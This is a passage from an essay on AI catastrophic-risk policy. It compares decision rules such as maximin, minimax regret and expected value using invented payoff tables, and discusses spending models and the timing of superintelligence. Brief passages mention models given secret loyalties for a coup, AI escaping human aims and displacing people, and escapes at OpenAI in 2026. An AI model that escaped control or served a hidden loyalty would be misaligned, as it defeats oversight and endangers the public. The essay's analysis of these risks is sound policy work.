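Cotra prefers two other remedies. The first is to require AI companies to sell any model that they use internally. This matches the row in the table of leads where both firms speed up on the same day, which keeps a three-month lead from growing. But it would also put the most dangerous models on sale. OpenAI now restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers for good reason, and a workable rule would probably have to let firms limit sales of such models to governments and vetted buyers, perhaps including rivals. The second remedy is to require companies to train their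 models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone to give a model a secret loyalty. One firm would still have the best AI, but it would be harder to misuse for a coup. Both remedies need an outsider to check that the firm complies.

### What a planner may assume

For the next year or so, a planner can reasonably expect a few firms to stay within months of one another and the lead to keep changing. A dangerous capability that appears at one firm will probably reach a rival within months, and a model that anyone can download within four to ten months. Rules should therefore apply to any developer whose models reach a given capability, not just to a named firm or the current leader. A rule that binds only today's leaders gives temporary protection, which may be worthwhile if someone uses the time to fix software or stock vaccines before other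 firms catch up.

Helping the most careful firm to win is a weaker plan than it sounds, because the firm would have to stay ahead while using up its lead on safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly as long as a model typically spends in first place. Such a delay can improve one firm's safety without giving it any influence over what the next firm does. Backers of the plan would also need to know that the firm will still be careful when it has far more money and power at stake.

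Counting on parity to last would be just as unwise. The acceleration may continue, the money may run out for all but one or two firms, or a government could merge several firms into a single project. Because the strongest models are internal, the public rankings could keep changing every few weeks while one firm built a large lead. A defence ministry that buys AI from two companies is well protected as long as their models stay close in capability. If one company got far ahead and stopped selling, the ministry's contract with the other would be worth little, and it would need a legal right of access to the leader's best model. It should seek that right while the firms are still close, before any has a lead to protect.

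## Choosing a rule when the probabilities are not known

A committee that has gathered estimates of the danger and kept all its options open still needs a way to choose. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for when the probabilities are unknown, but they can lead to different choices even in a table with three rows and two columns. The payoffs in this table are invented.

| Action | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
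|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | −100 |
| Prepare | 98 | −40 |
| Halt | 0 | −10 |

The payoffs are measured in points. Zero stands for life without more advanced AI, and −100 stands for catastrophe, which here means human extinction. If AI is dangerous, carrying on certainly leads to extinction. Preparing prevents it six times in ten. Halting prevents it nine times in ten, rather than always, because somebody else might still build the AI. The payoffs of −40 for preparing and −10 for halting are therefore averages. If AI is benign, preparing reduces the payoff from 100 to 98, and halting reduces it to 0. The table leaves out monetary costs and the value of waiting for evidence.

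### What each rule picks

One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree on discarding dominated actions, but he calls the choice among the remaining actions the fundamentally hard part. Here, none of the three actions is dominated. Carrying on is best if AI is benign, and halting is best if it is dangerous. Preparing beats halting if AI is benign and beats carrying on if it is dangerous.

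The other rules give each action a score. In the formulas, *w*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of action *a* in state *s*, and *p* in the scores is the chance that AI is dangerous.

| Rule | Pick the action *a* with | Carry on | Prepare | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | the highest sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *w*(*a*, *s*) | 100 − 200*p* | 98 − 138*p* | −10*p* |
| Maximin | the highest minimum over *s* of *w*(*a*, *s*) | −100 | −40 | −10 |
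| Minimax regret | the lowest maximum over *s* of [best payoff in *s* − *w*(*a*, *s*)] | 90 | 30 | 100 |
| Lowest expected value, with *p* from 0.4% to 12% | the highest minimum, over the probabilities in the set, of the expected value | 76 | 81.4 | −1.2 |

Expected value weights each payoff by its probability. Preparing beats carrying on when 98 − 138*p* is more than 100 − 200*p*, so when *p* is above about 3.2%. It beats halting when 98 is more than 128*p*, so when *p* is below about 76.6%. Two people who put the danger at 5% and 70% should therefore both choose to prepare, even though their estimates are far apart.

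Someone who follows maximin compares actions only by their worst payoffs, and so chooses to halt, even if the chance of danger is one in a million.

The minimax regret rule is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an action's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state. If AI is benign, the best payoff is 100, so the regrets are 0 for carrying on, 2 for preparing and 100 for halting. If AI is dangerous, the best payoff is −10, so the regrets are 90, 30 and 0 respectively. Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, 30.

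The last rule suits a committee that has a range of estimates and no way to choose among them. It scores each action by its lowest expected value across the range. The range runs from 0.4%, roughly the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, to 12%, the level that a quarter of the tournament's experts exceeded. Preparing scores highest over this range, though at 0.4% alone, carrying on would score 99.2 and preparing 97.4. The estimates probably understate *p*, because forecasters expect precautions and *p* is the chance that AI is dangerous without them.

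The lowest-expected-value rule comes from a 1989 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions chooses as if applying this rule to some set of probabilities. One condition is aversion to uncertainty, meaning that a person who is indifferent between two gambles considers a mixture of them, which hedges one against the other, at least as good as either. The rule also explains the choices that Ellsberg's colleagues made about his urn. If the chance of black could be anything from zero to two in three, the lowest expected winnings are $33 for bet A, nothing for B, $33 for C and $67 for D. Someone using the rule therefore takes A over B and D over C, as most people did.

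This rule is the same as expected value when the set contains a single probability, and it becomes maximin when the set contains every probability from 0 to 1. The committee therefore sets how pessimistic the rule is by choosing whose estimates to include. Every action in this table does worse as danger becomes more likely, so only the highest probability in the set affects the choice. If the committee included 80%, the highest answer from the Gothenburg mathematicians, the rule's choice would switch to halting.

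### If extinction counts for more

Someone who cares about the generations that would never be born might think −100 is far too mild a score for extinction. If extinction counts as −1,000 and everything else stays the same, the payoffs in the dangerous state become −1,000 for carrying on, −400 for preparing and −100 for halting.

| Rule | If extinction counts as −100 | If extinction counts as −1,000 |
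|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Prepare, if *p* is between 3.2% and 76.6% | Prepare, if *p* is between 0.33% and 24.6% |
| Lowest expected value, with *p* from 0.4% to 12% | Prepare | Prepare |
| Minimax regret | Prepare | Halt |
| Maximin | Halt | Halt |

Carrying on is now worth 100 − 1,100*p*, preparing 98 − 498*p* and halting −100*p*. The same algebra gives new limits of 2/602 (about 0.3%) and 98/398 (about 25%). The whole range from 0.4% to 12% lies between them, so expected value now favours preparing throughout. Minimax regret instead switches to halting, whose largest regret is 100, compared with 300 for preparing and 900 for carrying on. It switches once extinction is valued below about −333, and the value of extinction cannot be looked up.

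The result also depends on how well preparation works. If preparing prevents a fraction *f* of the catastrophes, and extinction counts as a loss of *K* points, preparing is better than carrying on when *f* × *K* × *p* is more than 2(1 − *p*). With *K* at 100 and *f* at 0.6, *p* has to exceed the original 3.2%. If preparation works only one time in ten, *p* has to exceed 16.7%, which is above the committee's whole range, so carrying on is better throughout that range. Nobody has measured *f*, and a government should probably ask whether its preparations would work before it asks which rule to use.

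Maximin and minimax regret depend on probabilities more than they seem to. The −10 for halting assumes that a halt fails one time in ten. If the committee instead lists "the halt holds" and "the halt fails" as separate states, and does the same for preparation, every action has extinction as its worst outcome, so maximin cannot choose between them. Minimax regret cannot either, because each action's largest regret is 100 (or 1,000 on the harsher payoffs). Expected value gives the same answer as before. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn of a similar weakness in infrastructure planning, where using these rules often replaces arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

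### The precautionary principle and maximin

Laws and treaties rarely mention maximin, but many contain the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up as "better safe than sorry". Part of its appeal comes from cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease until it was too late to prevent much of the harm. In its weak form, the principle holds that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. Sunstein (2002) finds this sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle*, and it seems uncontroversial.

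The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule does nearly the reverse, putting the burden on whoever wants to restrict AI. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, rejects the strong form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), calling it "literally paralyzing" because every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A halt to AI might delay a cure for a disease that kills millions, so a strict reading would forbid the halt as well as the AI.

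Sunstein later defended a narrower version for catastrophes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), which gives three grounds for taking precautions against the worst case. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. And sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. Only the last ground is a reason to use a rule other than expected value. The first two are reasons to think that governments will do too little even by the standard of expected value.

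The law professor Matthew Tokson applied maximin to AI in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that regulators have often acted on dangers nobody could measure precisely, such as pandemics and genetically modified crops. When a new technology has uncertain costs and benefits and a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, he thinks officials should choose the policy with the best worst case. For AI, that means regulating now instead of waiting for better estimates. He says most AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more, but the median in one version of the 2023 survey was 5%.

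Tokson is right that uncertainty alone is no excuse for inaction, but his use of maximin is less convincing. He praised California's SB 1047, a bill requiring basic safety measures from frontier developers, as a small step in the right direction. In the invented table, the bill would be a form of preparing, which maximin picks only if halting is not an option. Tokson also allows that regulation might be unjustified if officials estimate that the benefits it blocks outweigh the harms, but maximin rules out that comparison. He also argues that experts can estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that AI becomes extremely capable, that it escapes human aims, and that it then displaces people, citing invasive species as one precedent. If they can, the case for a rule that ignores probabilities is weaker.

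Sunstein (2020) is more doubtful about maximin. In *Maximin*, he calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce people's well-being, but he lists conditions in which it is attractive. In two of them, an ordinary calculation would favour eliminating the worst case anyway, because it is either fairly likely or bad enough to make up for being unlikely. In another, officials cannot assign probabilities at all.

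The argument for that last case goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. Sunstein (2024) explains in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that Rawls thought maximin made most sense when three conditions all held: nobody can estimate the probabilities, the chooser cares very little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options have outcomes the chooser can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner, who built a precautionary principle on these conditions, gives an example. Option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. When the probabilities are unknown, B looks like the only sane choice, because an extra $50 is worth so little compared with a life.

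AI fits the condition about unacceptable outcomes very well. It fits the one about gains badly, because the gains might include cures, cheap energy and much else that people value highly. The dispute over p(doom) is about whether AI fits the condition about probabilities. Economists object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes the probabilities are known, but he concedes that it has force when officials know that every plausible probability is small. Legislators would count extinction by AI as such a case if they trusted the superforecasters, but not if they trusted Christiano.

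Sunstein proposes that officials ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much they would lose by avoiding the worse one. They can answer both questions without probabilities. On the original payoffs, halting scores 30 points more than preparing in the dangerous state but 98 fewer in the benign one, so maximin looks like a poor guide. If extinction is scored at −1,000, halting gains 300 points in the dangerous state and still loses 98 in the benign one, so maximin looks much better. Minimax regret makes the same comparison between these two actions.

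Maximin faces a harder problem when both acting and not acting could lead to catastrophe. Suppose the committee adds a third state, in which AI is benign and is also the only thing that could stop a terrible pandemic. Carrying on is worth 100 in that state, preparing 98 and halting −150. The worst possible outcome now comes from halting, so maximin switches to preparing, although nobody has learned anything new about whether AI is dangerous. Anyone can defeat a policy this way by imagining a sufficiently awful consequence of it. Gardiner would count only realistic threats, which is sensible but requires a judgement of likelihood, and maximin was supposed to work without one.

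Sunstein adds that a society facing many uncertain dangers could spend all its resources on a few of them and have none left for harms it knows are likely. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including against AI, when a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### The case for minimax regret, and an irrelevant option

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued for minimax regret for more than twenty years. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace the rule to Savage, who suggested it in 1951 while criticizing maximin as too pessimistic. They find it appealing because an action's largest regret measures how far the action could fall short of the best available choice. The rule treats needless caution and needless risk as the same kind of mistake and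 compares them by size.

Regret also excludes losses that no decision can change. Suppose the committee adds a state in which AI kills everyone whatever anybody does, and decisions affect only how much people enjoy AI's benefits beforehand. Carrying on scores −100, preparing −101 and halting −105. Maximin now recommends carrying on, because it scores one point higher than preparing in this state. The regrets in the new state are only 0, 1 and 5, so minimax regret still picks preparing. Anderson and Zachary consider this property a main reason planners like minimax regret. Britain's National Grid has used the rule, under the name "least worst regret", to choose each year which parts of the electricity network to reinforce.

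Maximin can also lead to the same choice whatever the evidence. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a government that knows how well people do under the present policy but knows only what share of them would prefer a new one. Because the new policy might be worse on average, a government using maximin keeps the old one however people vote. A government using minimax regret adopts the new policy if the share who prefer it is larger than average welfare under the old one, measured from 0 to 1. If average welfare is now 0.6, the new policy needs more than 60% support.

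Manski shows that a planner who follows minimax regret would divide people between two options where that is possible. Suppose a hospital group believes that its current method of diagnosis succeeds between 40% and 70% of the time and that an AI-based method succeeds between 30% and 90%. Under maximin, everyone stays on the current method. Under minimax regret, five patients in nine get the new method, which limits the loss whichever method is better. This doesn't work for extinction, because Manski's formula assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. A country that allowed dangerous AI in half its territory would expose the other half too.

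The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an action nobody would choose can change which action the rule selects. A lobbyist could change the result for the original table by proposing a fourth action, racing ahead with no precautions, and claiming that it would be worth 190 points if AI is benign and −105 if AI is dangerous.

| Action | Regret if benign | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
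|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Prepare | 92 | 30 | 92 |
| Halt | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Race ahead | 0 | 95 | 95 |

The rule now picks carrying on. It does not pick racing ahead, but adding that option has made preparing rank below carrying on. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding an option with suitable payoffs can make the rule pick any action that is strictly best in at least one state, and they warn that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this.

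Defenders of the rule accept a weaker requirement, that an added option should not change the choice if some existing option does at least as well in every state. Minimax regret meets this requirement, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds it into its account of the rule. The lobbyist's option changes the choice only because its claimed payoff in the benign state is the highest, so the committee can ask for evidence for the 190. If the figure is accurate, it arguably should matter, since the committee has learned that caution means forgoing more than it thought.

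That is a fair defence for a committee with time to check every claim. A committee without that time could avoid the problem by using the rule based on a set of probabilities. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that under this rule the order of two actions never depends on what else is on the list. Minimax regret cannot be repaired without losing its independence from probabilities. Anderson and Zachary show that any reasonably well-behaved rule based on regrets that passes the full test must be equivalent to expected value with some fixed set of weights.

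The rule can also give odd results when a government splits up its decisions. In another of their examples, adapted here, two identical safety projects are either both needed or both unnecessary. Carrying out a project brings a regret of 3 if it is unnecessary, and skipping it brings a regret of 4 if it is needed. Two ministries that each decide on one project would both go ahead, since the largest regret is 3 for going ahead and 4 for skipping. A cabinet deciding on both projects would approve only one, because its largest regret would be 4 with one project, 6 with both and 8 with neither.

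A more serious worry for AI is that minimax regret ignores the estimates people already have. With only two actions and two states, it selects the same action as maximising expected value with a 50% probability on each state. On the harsher payoffs it therefore selects halting over preparing, although preparing has the higher expected value at every probability from 0.4% to 12%. Manski, who has for years criticised researchers for pretending to know more than they do, would answer that planners should not rely on probabilities without a credible basis. But planners can decline to pick a number between 0.4% and 12% without acting as if the probability were 50%.

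### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Expected value has its own well-known problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. He claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal in days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is then worth 100 happy days on average, while the wallet is worth only one. Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

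Yudkowsky argued that the amount someone promises can grow much faster than the promise becomes harder to believe. A few extra symbols turn a large number into a vastly larger one, but they may not make the claim seem much less probable.

The invented table has the same weakness. With a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI, preparing would still beat carrying on if extinction were scored below about −3.3 billion, and halting would beat preparing if it were scored below about −330 billion. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger robs one of Pascal's descendants with a better argument, based on research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. A critic of AI safety could say that its advocates use the same kind of argument on governments.

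The simplest reply is that the estimated chances of an AI catastrophe are not tiny. Even 0.4% is 40 trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger, and people buy insurance against much less likely dangers. The LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people now use the mugger's name for any argument that combines low odds with high stakes, including arguments about AI. But the reply covers only the chance of catastrophe, and a particular measure may have only a tiny chance of preventing it. If a grant reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it saves eight of the eight billion people alive on average, which could be good value. If we count 10 quadrillion possible future people, it saves ten million, and almost any grant with a story about how it reduces the risk would seem worth funding.

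Another reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Pascal says this early in Bostrom's dialogue, when he rates the chance of receiving 20,000 livres much lower than the chance of receiving 100, and that the mugger doesn't object. If belief falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise never makes the offer more attractive. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" along these lines, which lowers the probability of any claim that one person can affect a vast number of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might lead people to dismiss such claims even when they are likely enough to act on. This matters for AI because a few hundred people at the frontier firms may each be able to affect a vast number of others.

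A planner could also ignore every probability below some cutoff. People live this way, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and the answer depends on how finely someone divides the danger. If an analyst splits a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance into ten thousand separate routes of one in ten million each, a cutoff of one in a million means the whole disaster is ignored. Or the planner could limit how bad any outcome can be rated. The table does this by fixing extinction at −100 or −1,000, and preparing then scores worse than carrying on once the danger is unlikely enough. The drawback is that further deaths hardly count once the total is close to the limit.

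None of this is a reason to prefer maximin, because someone who follows it is easier to rob than Pascal was. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so the mugger doesn't need to promise a reward large enough to outweigh the odds against him. He only has to describe a disaster worse than losing a wallet and get it onto the list of possible states.

### What the rules agree on

A hospital, an insurer or a small country can only choose between carrying on and preparing, and most of the rules lead to the same choice. Preparing is the better option under maximin and minimax regret with both sets of payoffs. It also has the higher expected value unless the chance of danger is below 3.2%, or below 0.33% if extinction counts as −1,000. These results assume that preparation costs little and works more often than not. A planner who doubts that could look for an action that does acceptably well in every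 plausible state instead of looking for the best one.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it objectively rational to choose an action that is at least as good under every probability in the set, and only subjectively rational to choose one because its lowest expected value is higher. For a government that could halt development within its borders, preparing has a higher expected value than halting at every probability from 0.4% to 12%, under both sets of payoffs. Anyone who accepts the range and the payoffs can therefore reject a halt without deciding how cautious to be. Preparing is better than carrying on at every probability in the range only if extinction counts as −1,000. If it counts as −100, a person who believes the low estimates can reasonably prefer to carry on, and the committee has to decide how much caution it owes to people who believe the high ones.

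The rules cannot determine how many points to deduct for extinction, or how to weigh the patients a halt might leave without a cure against people who haven't been born. Manski concedes that when no action dominates, a planner can call a choice reasonable but never optimal. A committee split between preparing and halting could ask each member to write down how bad extinction is on the table's scale and how often they expect preparation to work. Members can look for evidence or pay someone to run a test if they disagree about how often preparation works, but they will have to vote if they disagree about how bad extinction is.

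## How much to spend, and when to act before the evidence is in

A government that decides to prepare must also decide how much to spend. The usual starting point is a break-even calculation, in which spending is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of the harm, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the cost. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which puts the value of 340 million American lives at $3.4 quadrillion. A programme costing $30 billion a year is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the probability of all Americans dying that year by more than about 1 in 113,000.

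### Why break-even is too easy

The $10 million figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. The figure is a poor guide to large risks, because hardly anyone could pay $10 million to escape certain death. The $3.4 quadrillion is about 118 years of American output, so by this calculation it would be worth spending a full year's output to cut the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

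Almost any proposal would pass a test this generous. A hundred lobbyists could each propose a $30 billion programme and claim that it reduces the risk by 1 in 113,000. All of the programmes would pass, at a total cost of $3 trillion a year, and nobody could measure whether any of them worked. Officials would be in much the same position as Pascal in the "Pascal's mugging" thought experiment, who is asked to pay for a tiny, unverifiable chance of a huge benefit.

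It helps to ask what share of the risk a programme has to remove, because engineers can at least argue about whether it could remove that much. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3%, or about 0.04% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The $30 billion would have to remove about 1/44 of that risk. On the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, it would have to remove nearly a fifth.

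The government should also repeat the calculation for each part of the programme. Suppose the first $10 billion cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and the full $30 billion cuts it by 1 in 90,000. The whole programme's benefit, about $38 billion, exceeds its cost. But the last $20 billion adds less than $4 billion of that benefit, so the government should spend only the first $10 billion.

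### Jones's estimate

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model that deals with some of these problems. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that people will develop AI and that it carries a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Every year until then, society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk. If it spends a share *x* of gross domestic product (GDP) each year, the remaining risk is

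δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−α*x*)]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which makes α about 6.9. Society spends more until the last dollar is worth as much in consumption as in expected lives saved. Jones counts only people alive today.

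| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count for as many again as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones compares these figures with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. He also ran the model ten million times with assumptions drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP across all runs and was at least 1% in 65% of them. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

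With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending drops to zero once the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.05% a decade, so someone who believed them would spend nothing. Someone who believed the experts' median of 3%, or almost 0.4% a decade, would spend about 5% of GDP. The dispute over p(doom) therefore greatly affects how much to spend, even where it doesn't change which action looks best.

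The weakest assumption is α, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes. One smooth curve also covers everything from the first grant to the baseline's $4.6 trillion a year, which is more than any field of research could absorb at once. The model supports adding government money until it visibly stops improving safety more strongly than it supports spending any particular share of GDP. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by standard cost-benefit analysis, and they stress that the case for spending much more on preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on the interests of distant generations.

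### Unlimited losses and several catastrophes

Jones's answer is finite because he treats extinction as a finite loss. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that without such a limit, the value of insuring against catastrophe can be infinite, a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. Suppose a dollar becomes four times as valuable to people whenever their consumption halves. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, the worst cases add less and less to the value of insurance, but if each is half as likely, they add more and more, and the total has no limit. Economists call the second kind of distribution "fat-tailed". Weitzman argued that people end up with fat tails when they have to estimate the structure of a system from limited data, and that society should then be willing to give up almost everything for a guaranteed bit of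 consumption in the worst future.

William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was criticising, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as people approach starvation. People don't behave as though the second condition were true, since they accept small risks of death for small rewards. Robert Pindyck added that if this value has a ceiling, thin tails can justify as much spending as fat ones. Weitzman accepted that a ceiling would make the answer finite, but nobody knows where to set it. For AI, the committee must therefore still decide how large a loss to assign to extinction.

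Governments also have to divide money between AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Pindyck showed that a government can make the wrong choice if it judges each threat separately. The example below applies their method to five identical threats, using invented numbers. People would give up 20% of their consumption for ever to remove any one threat on its own, and removing each one costs 15%.

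| Threats removed | Most that people would give up | What it costs | Net gain, as a change in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 33% | 28% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 43% | 39% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 48% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 56% | 56% | −0.2% |

Removing any one of the five threats passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but the best policy is to remove only two, and removing all five is slightly worse than removing none. This is because people who have already paid for some programmes have less money left, so each further dollar matters more to them. The effect is smaller when the programmes are cheap. A $30 billion programme costs about 0.1% of American GDP, so a finance ministry can safely judge it without considering the other programmes, but it can't do that with spending as large as Jones's 15.8% of GDP.

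The budget should be larger when one catastrophe can trigger another. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reports that when researchers added five interacting climate tipping points to an economic model, the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon rose nearly eightfold. An AI-assisted cyberattack that disabled hospitals during an epidemic would be a similar combination, and budgets set separately for cyberattacks and epidemics would not account for it.

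### What it is worth to wait

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when one choice can't be undone and better information is coming. The value it misses is now called option value. Suppose a government can allow the release of a powerful AI system now, or in a year, when tests will have shown whether it is safe. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, in which case it brings benefits of 10 in the first year and 90 afterwards. If it is dangerous, releasing it does irreversible harm of 200.

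| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 |
| Release in a year, whatever the tests show | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200 = 32 |
| Release in a year only if the tests show it is safe | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |

Releasing the system now is worth 40, so an official who compared that only with never releasing it would approve the release. Waiting for the tests is worth 72, and waiting without them is worth 32. The difference, 40, is the option value. Provided the tests never fail a safe system, waiting is better than releasing now even if they catch only slightly more than one dangerous system in five.

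Waiting can also cause permanent losses. A patient who dies during the year can't benefit from a cure released at the end of it, and a country that holds back may lose an industry to a rival. Releasing the system now is better if the chance of losing the whole opportunity during the year is more than 44%. If the government could withdraw a dangerous system after a year, limiting the harm to 20, releasing now would be worth 76, slightly more than waiting. So the argument for delay depends on the harm being harder to reverse than the loss of benefits.

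Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy that adopts a technology one sector at a time and can't easily reverse its adoption. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year, five years without a disaster lower the chance that it is dangerous to about 3.5%. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose by being wrong.

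Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that the best rate of AI adoption depends on how regulators learn about its harms. His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* shows that if regulators discover harms only when people use AI, faster adoption can be better because the harms come to light sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption. He is probably right about chatbots that give bad legal advice. But use is a poor way to learn about dangers such as an engineered epidemic, so for these regulators need tests that don't require releasing the system. Gans (2024) also warns that uncertainty about future rules can itself do harm, citing a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' liability.

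### The lives lost to delay

Nick Bostrom, whose work drew much attention to extinction risk, makes the most forceful case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If AI kills everyone with probability *x*, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

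That compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best wait depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% of what remains | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% of what remains | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
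| 50% of what remains | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Some of these waits are short because of how the model handles ageing. Bostrom gives everybody the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That produces the right life expectancy, but it means that 2.5% of people die every year, when the real figure is about 0.8%. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who die that year and whom a successful launch would have saved. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the first year's wait lowers it by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people die whom a launch would have saved, so the best wait is only eight months. With the real death rate and nothing else changed, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7%, which takes nine or ten years.

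The ethical assumption matters more. Bostrom counts only the length and quality of existing people's lives. By that measure, a treatment that killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each would be an improvement. LessWrong commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that living people also want their children to survive and humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed and said he would not endorse this measure as a complete view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58 he is old enough to gain from an early cure for ageing, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65.

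Alternatives to superintelligence also weaken the case for haste. In an earlier model by Jones, people might accept a fairly large risk of extinction if AI also reduced mortality. Houlden, in *The AI Dilemma*, allowed the economy to grow without advanced AI, which weakened the case for accepting high risks. Bostrom likewise finds that an independent breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait.

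Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than you would expect from the 97% figure. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety from the system itself. The length of the pause should depend on how the system does in tests. This advice assumes that a finished system is safe to keep in a laboratory, which is harder to believe after the escapes at OpenAI in 2026. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as coming so early that people refuse to pause again, or driving the work into secret military programmes.

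### Why preparation can't wait for proof

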